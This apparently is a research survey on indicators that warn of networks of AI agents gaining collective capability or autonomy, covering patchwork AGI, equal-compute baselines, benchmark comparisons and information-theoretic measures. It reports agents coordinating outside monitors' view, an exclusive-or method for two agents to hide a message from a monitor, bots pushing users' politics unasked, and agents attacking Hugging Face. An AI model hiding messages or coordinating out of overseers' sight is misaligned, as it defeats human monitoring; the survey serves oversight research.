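# Early-warning indicators of general capability and autonomy in networks of AI agents

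## What a transition in an agent network would be

AI developers increasingly release their models as agents, programs that take a goal, choose the steps towards it, call tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and work for a long time before a person checks the result. Many of these agents work alongside others, handing one another tasks, writing to the same files, paying for one another's services, or just acting on the same websites and markets. Researchers who study such groups worry that a group may become able to do things, across many fields, that none of its members can do, or may begin to follow a course that no person set for it. An early-warning indicator is a measurable quantity that should move before such a change is complete, early enough for someone to investigate and, if necessary, intervene.

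Candidate indicators come from fields as different as benchmark design, information theory, network analysis and the study of tipping points in ecosystems. All of them depend on what event they should warn of, and there is no agreed definition of that event. The terms used to describe it (agent, capability, autonomy) are also loose enough to cause confusion.

### Agents, networks and collective capability

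Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, show that leading developers emphasize different things when they define "agent". OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. A program that only calls a tool and one that pursues a long objective unaided may both be called agents, although they need quite different tests. Here, "agent" means an AI model that acts through tools over many steps with some independence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and describes agents that send email, run shell commands and manage files.

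An agent network is a set of agents that exchange messages, tasks, payments or files, or that affect one another through a shared environment. Two agents can influence each other through that environment without sending any message for a monitor to read. Ants do this when they leave pheromone trails for other ants to follow. Gharbawi describes this mechanism as a natural precedent for distributed AI in *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. Agents that edit the same code or trade in the same market affect one another in a similar way.

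Collective capability is what a network can do that its best member cannot do alone with the same resources. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the termite mound as its main example, since a colony can build one but a single termite cannot. The paper distinguishes such cases from accumulation, where many small contributions add up to a large one. The condition "with the same resources" also helps exclude accumulation. Ten copies of a model that each read a tenth of an archive will finish sooner than one copy, but one copy given ten times as long could also read the whole archive. A cleaner example in the paper is the actor-critic algorithm from machine learning, in which one component picks actions without considering the long run and another only scores them, yet the pair can learn to plan far ahead.

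### Capability without autonomy, and autonomy without capability

Autonomy is the degree to which a network sets and pursues its own course without human instruction. It is distinct from capability, which is easiest to see in a single agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something developers choose. It describes five versions of an imaginary agent with the same model, tools, working environment and request, which differ only in the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a good deal if it runs continuously in the background unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the distinction to governance by rating an agent's inherent technical capability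 on a separate scale from the autonomy its operator permits.

A group of agents can also be capable without being autonomous, or the reverse. Hammond and colleagues imagine narrow systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals, which together could design dangerous compounds far outside the range of any one of them. If a chemist had to approve every round, the group would keep this collective capability but lose nearly all its autonomy. Their example of moderation bots shows the reverse. Each bot on a social network is instructed only to raise engagement or to filter out content that users dislike, yet together the bots slowly push users' political views in one direction, which nobody asked them to do. The group acts autonomously but needs no special ability to do so, since a single bot with the same powers over the same feeds could have the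 same effect.

Both cases are hypothetical. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* are real, and they are closer to the moderation bots. They carried out sub-tasks on their own but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner.

Almost every agent has some autonomy over means, in that it chooses how to reach a goal somebody gave it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from autonomy over ends, where a system generates its own goals. A transition in autonomy would mainly concern ends. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a system, which can be a group of programs, when doing so helps to predict what the system does. For example, the goal of building a mound helps to predict how a termite colony behaves but is of little use for predicting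 what one termite does. This rule doesn't require the system to have an inner life, and a monitor can test whether ascribing a goal to a network improves predictions of its behaviour.

Autonomy ratings of single agents can understate the autonomy of a network. Feng and colleagues define an agent's "user" as whoever makes the initial request for its services, whether human or AI. In a long chain of delegation, a person makes only the first request and agents make the rest, so every agent may consult its user even though almost no questions reach a human. Each agent would then score low on autonomy while the network as a whole scores high. The definition above therefore refers specifically to human instruction.

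A transition, then, is the change, sudden or gradual, to a network with broad collective capability, with autonomy, or with both.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

The fullest account of a transition in capability is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2025, revised May 2026). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety methods are designed for AGI that arrives as a single model from a single institution, which can test it and add safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI may first arise from a patchwork of agents that coordinate with one another, though none is generally intelligent alone. The agents would have complementary skills and would delegate each task to the one best at it, or split the task up if none was good enough.

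Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis report. Agent A, an orchestrator, receives the job and divides it. It sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specializes in parsing documents, extracts revenue, net income and similar figures from the filings. Agent D, which can execute code, runs a trend analysis on those figures together with the market context. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In their view, the group has a capability, financial analysis, that no single agent in it has.

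The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because A might well manage the report alone if it had B's search tool, C's parser and D's code interpreter. The group's advantage over its best member would then come from how the tools are distributed, and it would disappear in a comparison on equal resources. Tomašev and colleagues count access to tools as a complementary strength alongside skill. That is probably right for judging what a particular network can do soon, since real agents do differ in their access. But a gain is weaker evidence of a transition if it disappears once a single agent has everyone's tools.

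Such networks would form partly because agents specialize. Developers tune an agent's scaffolding, the prompts and control code wrapped around a model, to one field, often at the expense of others, so agents come to differ in their skills even when the underlying models are alike. Shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find and call on one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that the spread of these standards may matter as much as the skills themselves. The network stays sparse while agents are expensive to deploy, but if standards bring the cost of integration close to zero, it could grow denser faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

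The argument from price is that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and a market develops for specialists and for the routers that choose among them. This is the weakest part of the case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind report, cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023. Tomašev and colleagues answer that a custom model may still be slightly cheaper than a cheap frontier model. A slight saving may not justify the trouble of coordination, though falling prices also make it affordable to run large numbers of agents at once.

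The hypothesis also depends on single agents remaining patchy for long enough. As evidence that they are patchy, Tomašev and colleagues note that most models manage software tasks of under three hours, but that figure is now out of date. By May 2026, METR, the evaluation organisation behind that line of measurement, had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chart puts the length of task that the model completes half the time at 16 hours or more of skilled human work. If a single model becomes general first, general capability will not have arrived through the patchwork, although groups of general agents would raise many of the same questions.

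The idea is older than its name. Eric Drexler's 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services held, in Tomašev and colleagues' summary, that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many modular services, each limited to a task, than from one monolithic agent. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) described a collective whose members are fairly alike and each generally intelligent, as humans are, and whose power comes from cooperation. He observed that the problem for chimpanzees was the accumulated culture of millions of humans, not the cleverness of any one human. Such a collective is not a patchwork, because its members are already general. *Position* (2026) returns to specialists and argues for building systems that break up tasks and assign them to agents with different biases, offering a mathematical case that such systems are a foreseeable route to AGI. Tomašev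 and colleagues worry more about networks that nobody designed as a whole, where no developer has the opportunity to build in safeguards.

### Recognising a patchwork

A laboratory can test a single model with standard evaluations. For a network, Tomašev and colleagues propose a different criterion. The network must routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. Requiring routine success excludes lucky runs. They do not specify where the threshold lies.

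Read strictly, the criterion misses a case that the hypothesis should cover. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of isolated specialists would be genuine general intelligence, even without the compression and analogy that some theorists demand. A network with a router in front of a hundred such specialists, each excellent in one field, might cover most human work. But some member could do any single task within a field alone, so the network would fail the criterion on each of those tasks. The criterion could instead include jobs that cross fields, or compare the whole range of the network with the whole range of its best member.

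The criterion also requires a list of members, and that list may change. Operators delete and restart agents, and agents may create their own proxies and sub-agents.

Tomašev and colleagues would track how complex a task the most capable coalitions can complete, how fast new collaborations produce qualitatively new capabilities, and whether the interaction graph (a map of the network with agents as nodes and their exchanges as links) is consolidating around stable, densely linked cores. All three indicators concern capability, so a monitor relying only on them could watch the moderation bots for years without detecting a problem.

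The transition may have no clear starting point. Skills can accumulate one agent or connection at a time, and any threshold on a continuous path is somewhat arbitrary, so Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to track growth rates as well as levels. No laboratory would launch a patchwork of agents that formed spontaneously, and they warn that people may not recognise it at once. The patchwork might not even need an orchestrator if agents can borrow or buy one another's skills directly.

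The same hypothesis allows for a sudden change. Suppose the network already has the necessary skills but does not combine them, because nothing matches tasks to agents well. A new orchestrator that is better at dividing work and choosing agents, tools and scaffolds would let the network use those skills together. A person or an automated process might introduce it.

The effect could be sharp. Some jobs need ten hand-offs and fail if any of them goes to an unsuitable agent. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, an orchestrator that chooses well 80 per cent of the time completes about 11 per cent of such jobs, while one that chooses well 98 per cent of the time completes about 82 per cent. This improvement happens without any agent learning anything. The change is less abrupt when measured by the quality of a single hand-off, which rises by only 18 percentage points. Genewein and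 colleagues similarly note that some apparent sudden jumps in AI ability may be artefacts of the metric.

### How speculative this is

Hammond and colleagues call the prospect of collective goals and capabilities among advanced agents "somewhat speculative". Emergent agency is the only risk in their report without a case study. They knew of simple termite-inspired robots that build structures without central control, but of no example of collective agency among language-model agents. The evidence on unsanctioned coordination has grown since they wrote in early 2025, but such coordination does not by itself show broad collective capability.

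Genewein and colleagues take group agents seriously as a path beyond AGI but are sceptical of present ones. They write that specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial, with the same generalist model given different prompts, and that the gains often come from parallel work. They list as an open research question whether a group of near-identical language models can achieve synergy at all. This bears directly on the patchwork hypothesis, whose central premise is that the members have different strengths.

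The doubts about autonomy are different. Ngo expected a collective to be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal intelligence because its members may have different goals, though he allowed that competition among them could push the collective towards dangerous behaviour. Gharbawi finds distributed AGI plausible but concedes that existing multi-agent systems lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence needs. He also reports critics' worry that subsystems would develop conflicting goals and the whole system would fragment. If these doubts are right, broad capability could well arrive some time before autonomy, or without it.

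Human participation further complicates the definition. A network may hire a human expert for a step it cannot do, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that general capability is almost trivial to achieve with a person in the loop. They would look at the scope of the human's role. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, outsourcing only narrow expert tasks or physical work, the network still counts as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". A monitor who adopts this rule needs to know who did the work and who set the objectives, which a log of completed tasks may not record.

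### From observation to decision

A monitor computes indicators from observations, such as logs of messages, tool calls, payments and results. For the financial-report network, an indicator could be the share of jobs the group completes minus the share its best member completes with the same tools and budget. An alarm is a rule that turns one or more indicators into a decision to investigate or intervene. For example, an alarm could go off when this gap has exceeded 20 percentage points for four weeks running in at least three fields. The decision may be made by a person or by an automatic circuit breaker that slows or halts the agents.

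Lead time and false alarm rate measure how good an alarm is. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the transition. The false alarm rate is the share of observation periods without a transition in which the alarm sounds. At a rate of 1 per cent, an alarm that runs daily would sound three or four times, on average, in a year without a transition. Both measures depend on observations that a monitor may not have. Hammond and colleagues point out that measures of emergence may need information about deployed agents that outsiders cannot get and that model providers cannot get from each other.

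The indicators fall into five families.

| Family | What a monitor computes | What a rise may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in what the group can solve | The gap between the network and its best member on the same tasks with the same resources | Collective capability |
| Statistical dependence between agents | Synergy, the information about an outcome that several agents carry jointly and none carries alone; redundancy, the information that several agents each carry | Agents that behave as one system |
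| Consolidation of the interaction graph | The density and persistence of links, and the share of resources that a subgroup holds | A core forming, with capability or power concentrated in it |
| Unsanctioned coordination | Channels, exchanges and joint actions that no person assigned | Autonomy |
| Growing fluctuations | The size and persistence of swings; loop gain, the factor by which one round of feedback amplifies a small difference between agents | An abrupt change of either kind drawing near |

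The families differ in how much advance warning is possible. A difference between agents sustains itself once loop gain exceeds one, and a network drifting towards that point may show larger and longer fluctuations beforehand. If somebody installed an orchestrator overnight, there would be no such warning, and a monitor could at best detect the jump in solved tasks within hours.

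## Measuring what the group can do that no member can

The most direct sign of collective capability is a gap between what a group solves and what its best member solves, and anyone with access to the agents can measure it. The monitor chooses tasks from several fields whose answers a program or an expert can score. It runs the group on these tasks and records the share solved and the compute used, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Then it runs each member alone on the same tasks, with the same tools and the group's entire compute budget, and subtracts the best solo score from the group's score in each field. Repeating the test every month gives a curve of the gap over time for each field.

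Suppose a group solves 62 per cent of 100 accounting tasks and its best member solves 55 per cent. This 7-point gap could easily be chance, because the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way if the two sets of runs are independent. Adding tasks or comparing the two runs task by task narrows the margin, but neither corrects for an unfair solo run.

### The equal-compute baseline

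Suppose ten agents each solve a task 20 per cent of the time, working separately and exchanging no messages. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If a perfect checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, as a good test suite does for code, the ten solve the task 89 per cent of the time. Someone who compared this with one attempt by one agent would wrongly attribute the 69-point gain to teamwork, when it came from making more attempts and checking them.

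The checker matters as much as the number of agents. Suppose the ten agents vote instead, and all the agents that err give the same wrong answer. The correct answer then wins a majority only if six or more agents find it, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes a 20 per cent chance of success on every task. An agent that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others has the same average score, but it solves no more tasks in ten attempts than in one. A monitor therefore has to run the repeated solo attempts to find the baseline, because it can't be worked out from an average score.

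He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, turn this into a grading scheme that they call the equal-budget ladder. They divide the tokens a group spent by the mean cost of one independent agent, which gives n, the number of independent agents the same tokens would pay for. If one agent solves task x with probability p_x, the share of tasks that at least one of n agents solves is

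T(n) = 1 − E[(1 − p_x)^n],

where E is the average over tasks. Researchers call this quantity pass@n. A group reaches level 1 if it beats a single agent, level 2 if it also beats the majority vote of n independent agents, and level 3 if it beats their pass@n. No method of choosing among independent answers can do better than pass@n, however good the judge. A group at level 3 must have found correct answers through what its members exchanged.

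Falling short of level 3 proves less. Where nobody has a reliable checker, the isolated agents could not actually achieve their pass@n score, so the vote is the more realistic baseline. Pass@n is the right baseline for mathematics with machine-checked proofs, or code with good tests.

The budget could also go to one agent that thinks for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and groups the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require chaining several facts together, and the single agents matched or beat the groups. They explain this with the data processing inequality from information theory. If agent A reads a document and passes a summary to agent B, the summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the document did, and it usually contains less. A single agent that uses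 everything it has read perfectly avoids this loss. The argument weakens when the agent uses a long context badly, and Tran and Kiela accept that groups then become competitive.

The argument for groups is that a single agent's errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.999 per cent of the time would complete a million steps without an error about once in 22,000 attempts. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which reviews the dispute, cites a million-step task that a system solved without error after splitting it into single steps, and a proof that a group's relative advantage grows without limit as tasks get deeper. In the paper's own model, further thinking eventually stops reducing a single agent's errors, and parallel attempts eventually stop helping because some errors have a common cause that affects every attempt. Suppose an agent fails 30 per cent of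 the time, and in a fifth of cases a common cause makes all attempts succeed or fail together. More attempts can bring the failure rate close to 6 per cent but not below it, which is still better than one long run whose error rate levels off at 10 per cent.

Which solo strategy is stronger therefore depends on the task, and a careful monitor would run both and subtract the better result.

### What controlled comparisons have found

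*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison so far, covering 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group. In the independent design, the agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs. The centralised design had an orchestrator, the decentralised design let agents debate as equals, and the hybrid design combined the two. Tools and prompts were the same throughout.

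| Benchmark | Kind of task | Change in success rate relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Common office activities | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | −19% with an orchestrator, +2% for independent agents |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | −15% to −2% |
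| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 35 per cent with a single agent to 63 per cent with a group led by an orchestrator, because the group could search news and filings in parallel, while the single agent searched them in turn and covered less. On PlanCraft, the same design cut success from 57 to 28 per cent. Crafting a wall in the game takes about three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials, and craft. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used up its budget on messages about these tasks. Across the benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

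Kim and colleagues equalised the maximum number of reasoning rounds, not tokens, so the groups may have used more tokens than the solo agent. The measured coordination overhead ran from 58 per cent for independent agents to 515 per cent for the hybrid design. The independent design is also weaker than the ten agents in the example above, since its aggregator neither votes nor checks, so its poor scores don't show that ten separate attempts are worse than one. On financial analysis, even this design gained 57 per cent, about seven tenths of the best group's advantage, without any communication between the workers. That looks more like accumulation than collective capability. On the two software benchmarks, each configuration faced only 20 tasks, too few to take a difference of a few per cent seriously.

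He and colleagues did match token use in their comparisons, and their results depended almost entirely on what each agent knew. When every agent saw the whole question, three published group methods running on a small model (9 billion parameters) did not beat a majority vote on any of six benchmarks. Groups of four larger agents (27 billion parameters) did no better than one agent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When agents have the same information, a message mostly repeats what its reader already knows, and several confident agents can outvote the one that is right.

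The results are different on HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions in which each agent holds some of the decisive facts and the facts they all share point to a wrong answer. Four agents that only forwarded their private facts got 96 per cent right, against a pass@n of 65 per cent. Agents that posted their reasoning to a common message board got 37 per cent right, because they shared conclusions drawn from partial facts and other agents adopted them.

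But each isolated agent in that baseline saw only one member's facts. He and colleagues also gave a single agent all the facts and the same budget, and it scored 94 per cent. The group's advantage was 31 points over the isolated agents but under 2 points over this agent, or about one task in 65. Nearly all of the gain came from pooling access, as in the financial-report example of Tomašev and colleagues.

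Another of their tests, DocSweep, gives stronger evidence of a group capability. The answer is spread across a collection of documents that every agent may open but none can read in full. When three agents each read a share and a fourth combined the findings, the group succeeded 93 per cent of the time, 76 percentage points above pass@n. The fairest remaining comparison would be with a single agent that works through the collection in stages and keeps notes.

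The way a group is organised can matter more than its members. The 37 and 96 per cent on HiddenBench come from the same model on the same decisions. In another experiment, four identical agents could each read only one message but could transfer that allowance to another agent. In about a third of runs, they made one agent a hub that read everything. Allowing transfers raised accuracy by 18 points, but the group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, about two thirds of them for coordination. When the model wrote a prompt describing the same hub for its own group, accuracy rose further, to 88 per cent, with less than half the tokens. This is a small-scale version of the overnight orchestrator. Testing a network only in its operators' arrangement gives a lower bound on what the same agents could do, so a monitor should try several arrangements.

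A monitor also cannot infer the group's score from ratings of its members. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared eight models on 25 simulated wildfire tasks and found that teams of middle-sized models did better than teams of the largest ones, whether human experts or a language model had designed the team's hierarchy.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

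OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group far larger than any of these. The Navier–Stokes equations govern how fluids flow, and whether an initially smooth flow can break down in finite time had been an open question for about 90 years. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents running an unreleased model to work on this and other famous problems. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that breakdown can occur when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, took another 17 hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) noted that review by outside mathematicians was still pending.

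OpenAI's staff steered the effort at several points. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them that result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. Partway through, they switched the agents to a better version of the model. The proof is strong evidence of what this whole arrangement could do, but much weaker evidence of what the network added, because OpenAI reported no comparison with an agent working alone.

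One of the two solo baselines, a single agent writing as many tokens as the whole group, is impractical. If 10,000 agents shared the work evenly, each wrote about 13 million tokens in 88 hours, and a single agent writing at that speed would need about a century to match their total. The other baseline, 10,000 agents with messaging switched off, is possible but expensive. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the company's best released model. At that price, rerunning the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million, consistent with the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

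Without an experiment, the available evidence is the opinion of Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI. In Patel's podcast interview *Noam Brown* (2026), he said that a group of agents is a way to use more computing power on a problem without waiting years for one agent to finish. He considers a group less efficient than a single agent, which has all the context to itself. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes him as crediting the multi-agent approach with less than 10 per cent of the proof and the model itself with the rest. He also thought that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, though OpenAI had not tried. His judgement carries some weight because he is playing down his own speciality, but it is still a guess.

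Other evidence on large groups mostly agrees with him. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 showed that performance improved most between one agent and ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. Economists model the useful work of N people as N to the power λ, where λ is 1 if nobody gets in anybody's way. The same article reports that Toby Ord of Oxford University estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to human teams. If that held for 10,000 agents, which is far from certain, they would do the work of 100 to 630. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also concludes that adding agents makes work faster, but that the gains on harder problems diminish very quickly. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets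 Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose beyond that, though this measures efficiency, not what the group can build.

Understanding AI describes one contrary result, from a September 2026 paper by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. Teams outscored individual agents on some benchmarks even when the individuals had ample time and resources, and the solo agent failed one task altogether. The teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. If this generalises, groups add some capability as well as speed.

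Speed matters to anyone monitoring a network, because a proof that arrives in four days calls for a different response from one that would arrive in a hundred years. But a group that is only faster than its members has no collective capability in the strict sense, so it makes sense to record the gap between them separately at equal compute and at equal time. A network with a large gap at equal time and none at equal compute is dangerous mainly in proportion to its computing power.

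Most of the controlled comparisons also used models not trained to cooperate, but this is changing. According to Understanding AI, Brown said that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to reach objectives together. He called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were among the first public signs that the training had succeeded. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that the trend will continue, because the benefits of parallel work grow as tasks get longer.

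He and colleagues ran a small, open version of such training on groups of 9-billion-parameter agents whose facts were split between them. The agents trained on messages that had passed the group's own automatic check, without a teacher or an answer key. The untrained group scored 25 points below pass@n. After one round it was 3 points below, and after two rounds 16 points above. In a variant of the experiment, the first round left the agents no more accurate alone, but their group gained about 18 points in a comparison that held individual success fixed. A laboratory that tested only single copies of this model would have missed that gain. This is perhaps the best argument for measuring groups directly, and for repeating the measurement whenever a developer updates the model.

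### Breadth

Research on human teams offers a way to test whether a group is good at one thing or at many. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave groups of two to five people tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as people who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the rest.

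The researcher makes a table with a row for each group and a column for each task, then correlates the columns. If every pair of m tasks has the same correlation r, the main common factor accounts for a share (1 + (m − 1)r)/m of the variation. For five tasks, that share is 20 per cent if the tasks are unrelated and 44 per cent if the correlations are 0.3, which is close to the 43 per cent in the first of Woolley's two studies. The factor was only weakly related to the members' intelligence, and more strongly related to their skill at reading other people's emotions and to how evenly they took turns in conversation.

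Psychologists have contested the finding. *Smart Groups of Smart People* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) tested 312 people and attributed about 80 per cent of the differences between groups to individual IQ. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with more than 1,300 groups and again found a common factor. How a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skill did. The later analysis is much larger, though several of its authors had also worked on the original idea.

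This work has barely started for AI groups. *Superminds Test* (2026) follows the human research and proposes placing probing agents in a society of agents and giving the society structured tasks, rather than inferring intelligence from how active it looks. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study that set out to identify a collective intelligence factor in groups of language-model agents and use it to design them. Kim and colleagues' results give a rough hint that any such factor may be weak, because no one design was best throughout. The centralised design was best on financial analysis, the decentralised one was best on web browsing and office work, and the hybrid one lost least on PlanCraft. But four designs and six benchmarks are far too few for a proper factor analysis.

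AI groups would be easier to study than human ones in one respect, because a researcher can assemble hundreds of them from the same model. If the groups used different models, the dispute over IQ would return in another form, because a stronger model tends to raise every score. Looking for the factor in the gaps between each group's score and its best member's would be safer than looking for it in the raw scores.

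A factor describes differences among many groups, but a monitor may have only one network to watch. The monitor could still estimate the factor on a reference population of test groups and then place the network on that scale. If the scale proved valid, a high position would suggest strength on tasks that nobody had yet tried, which would help in assessing general capability. Until then, it is more reliable to report the gap in each field and the number of fields where it is clearly above zero. An average could hide large differences between fields, since a gap of 30 points in finance and one of minus 20 in planning average out at plus 5.

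### Apparent jumps and saturated tests

A sudden rise in the gap could mean that the network has changed or that the score exaggerates a gradual improvement. Researchers have already debated this about single models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored at chance and larger ones abruptly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring was largely responsible. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, an answer with one wrong digit counts as a failure. When they instead scored models of the GPT-3 family by how many symbols had to change to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules,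 one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only for ranking the right option first.

One reply is that exact success often matters, since a proof with one false step is invalid and a cyberattack that fails at the last stage does not get in. The other is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against a model's prediction error in training. On several tasks, performance stayed at chance until that error fell below a certain level, even under continuous scoring. The critique therefore explains many jumps but not all, and it does not imply that a smooth underlying improvement is harmless.

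In groups, a jump can also come from a change in behaviour. When He and colleagues allowed their agents to hand over reading allowances, three smaller or sparser Qwen models did so in under 3 per cent of runs, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so in 61 per cent. These figures count what the agents did, so the difference did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. It is unclear whether size caused the difference, because the 27-billion-parameter model also belonged to a newer generation than the other three.

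A monitor can get some lead time by scoring the parts of a job as well as the whole, such as the share of hand-offs that reach a suitable agent, and by running the same task many more times. If a group succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a test of 50 runs has a 5 per cent chance of catching at least one success, and a test of 3,000 runs has a 95 per cent chance. With the larger test, the monitor would see the success rate climb from one in a thousand to one in a hundred while an ordinary benchmark still showed zero.

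A high solo score limits the gain a group can show. If the best member alone solves 95 per cent of the tasks, the group can beat it by at most 5 percentage points, however capable the group is. This limit may partly explain the 45 per cent rule of Kim and colleagues, since a solo score of 35 per cent leaves room for a relative gain of 186 per cent, while a score of 90 per cent leaves room for only 11 per cent.

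Saturation can also make the gap fall while the group improves. He and colleagues trained a group of four agents over several generations on PlanBench, a test of planning with stacked blocks. The group's score rose from 61 to 86 to 94 per cent, then stayed at 94. A single agent's first draft scored 37, 48, 59 and then 63 per cent, so the gap went from 24 points to 38, 35 and 31. It peaked early, then shrank as the group reached the ceiling and its members kept improving. These runs did not equalise compute, but the pattern would be the same if they had. Someone who monitored only the gap would conclude that the danger had peaked, even though the group was solving more problems than ever.

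The monitor therefore has to report absolute scores alongside the gap, and replace tasks before the group solves nearly all of them. It should run the old and new sets together for a while, or the change of test will look like a jump in capability. Open research problems are the least likely to run out, and they need no answer key when a computer can check the proof. But each one can surprise the monitor only once, and at the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort, running one agent alone for comparison costs millions of dollars each time.

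## Testing whether agents behave as one system

Measuring a performance gap requires tasks with checkable answers and, for large groups, very expensive solo runs. A monitor with logs of the agents' actions can instead measure how well the behaviour of one agent, or of several together, predicts what the group does next. If ten agents merely work side by side, the record of one should help little in predicting what the rest do. If they have begun to act as one system, the group's next move will depend on how their actions combine. Information theory has measures for this that work without checkable answers, even when the agents never exchange a message.

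### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of it. The mutual information between two variables, X and Y, is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is what remains after learning X. Suppose agent B buys or sells a share equally often, and its choice matches agent A's 90 per cent of the time. Seeing A's choice then removes 0.53 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about B's. The measure is symmetric, so it can't show whether A leads B, B leads A, or both react to the same news.

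Each agent alone can have zero mutual information with an outcome even when the agents together have a lot. If you flip two coins and set Y to 1 when they land differently and 0 when they match, seeing one coin doesn't help you predict Y, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. Seeing both gives you Y exactly, which is one bit of information. Two agents could use this rule, called exclusive-or, to hide a message. One would post random bits, and the other would post the message combined with those bits. Either post alone looks like noise, so someone who checked the agents one at a time would not find the message.

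Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, separates this kind of information from others. It splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

If two agents have read the same weather forecast, their information about tomorrow's rain is redundant. If only one has read it, the information is unique to that agent. In the coin example, the information is purely synergistic. The information X₁ carries about Y on its own, I(X₁; Y), is the redundant part plus X₁'s unique part, and the same holds for X₂.

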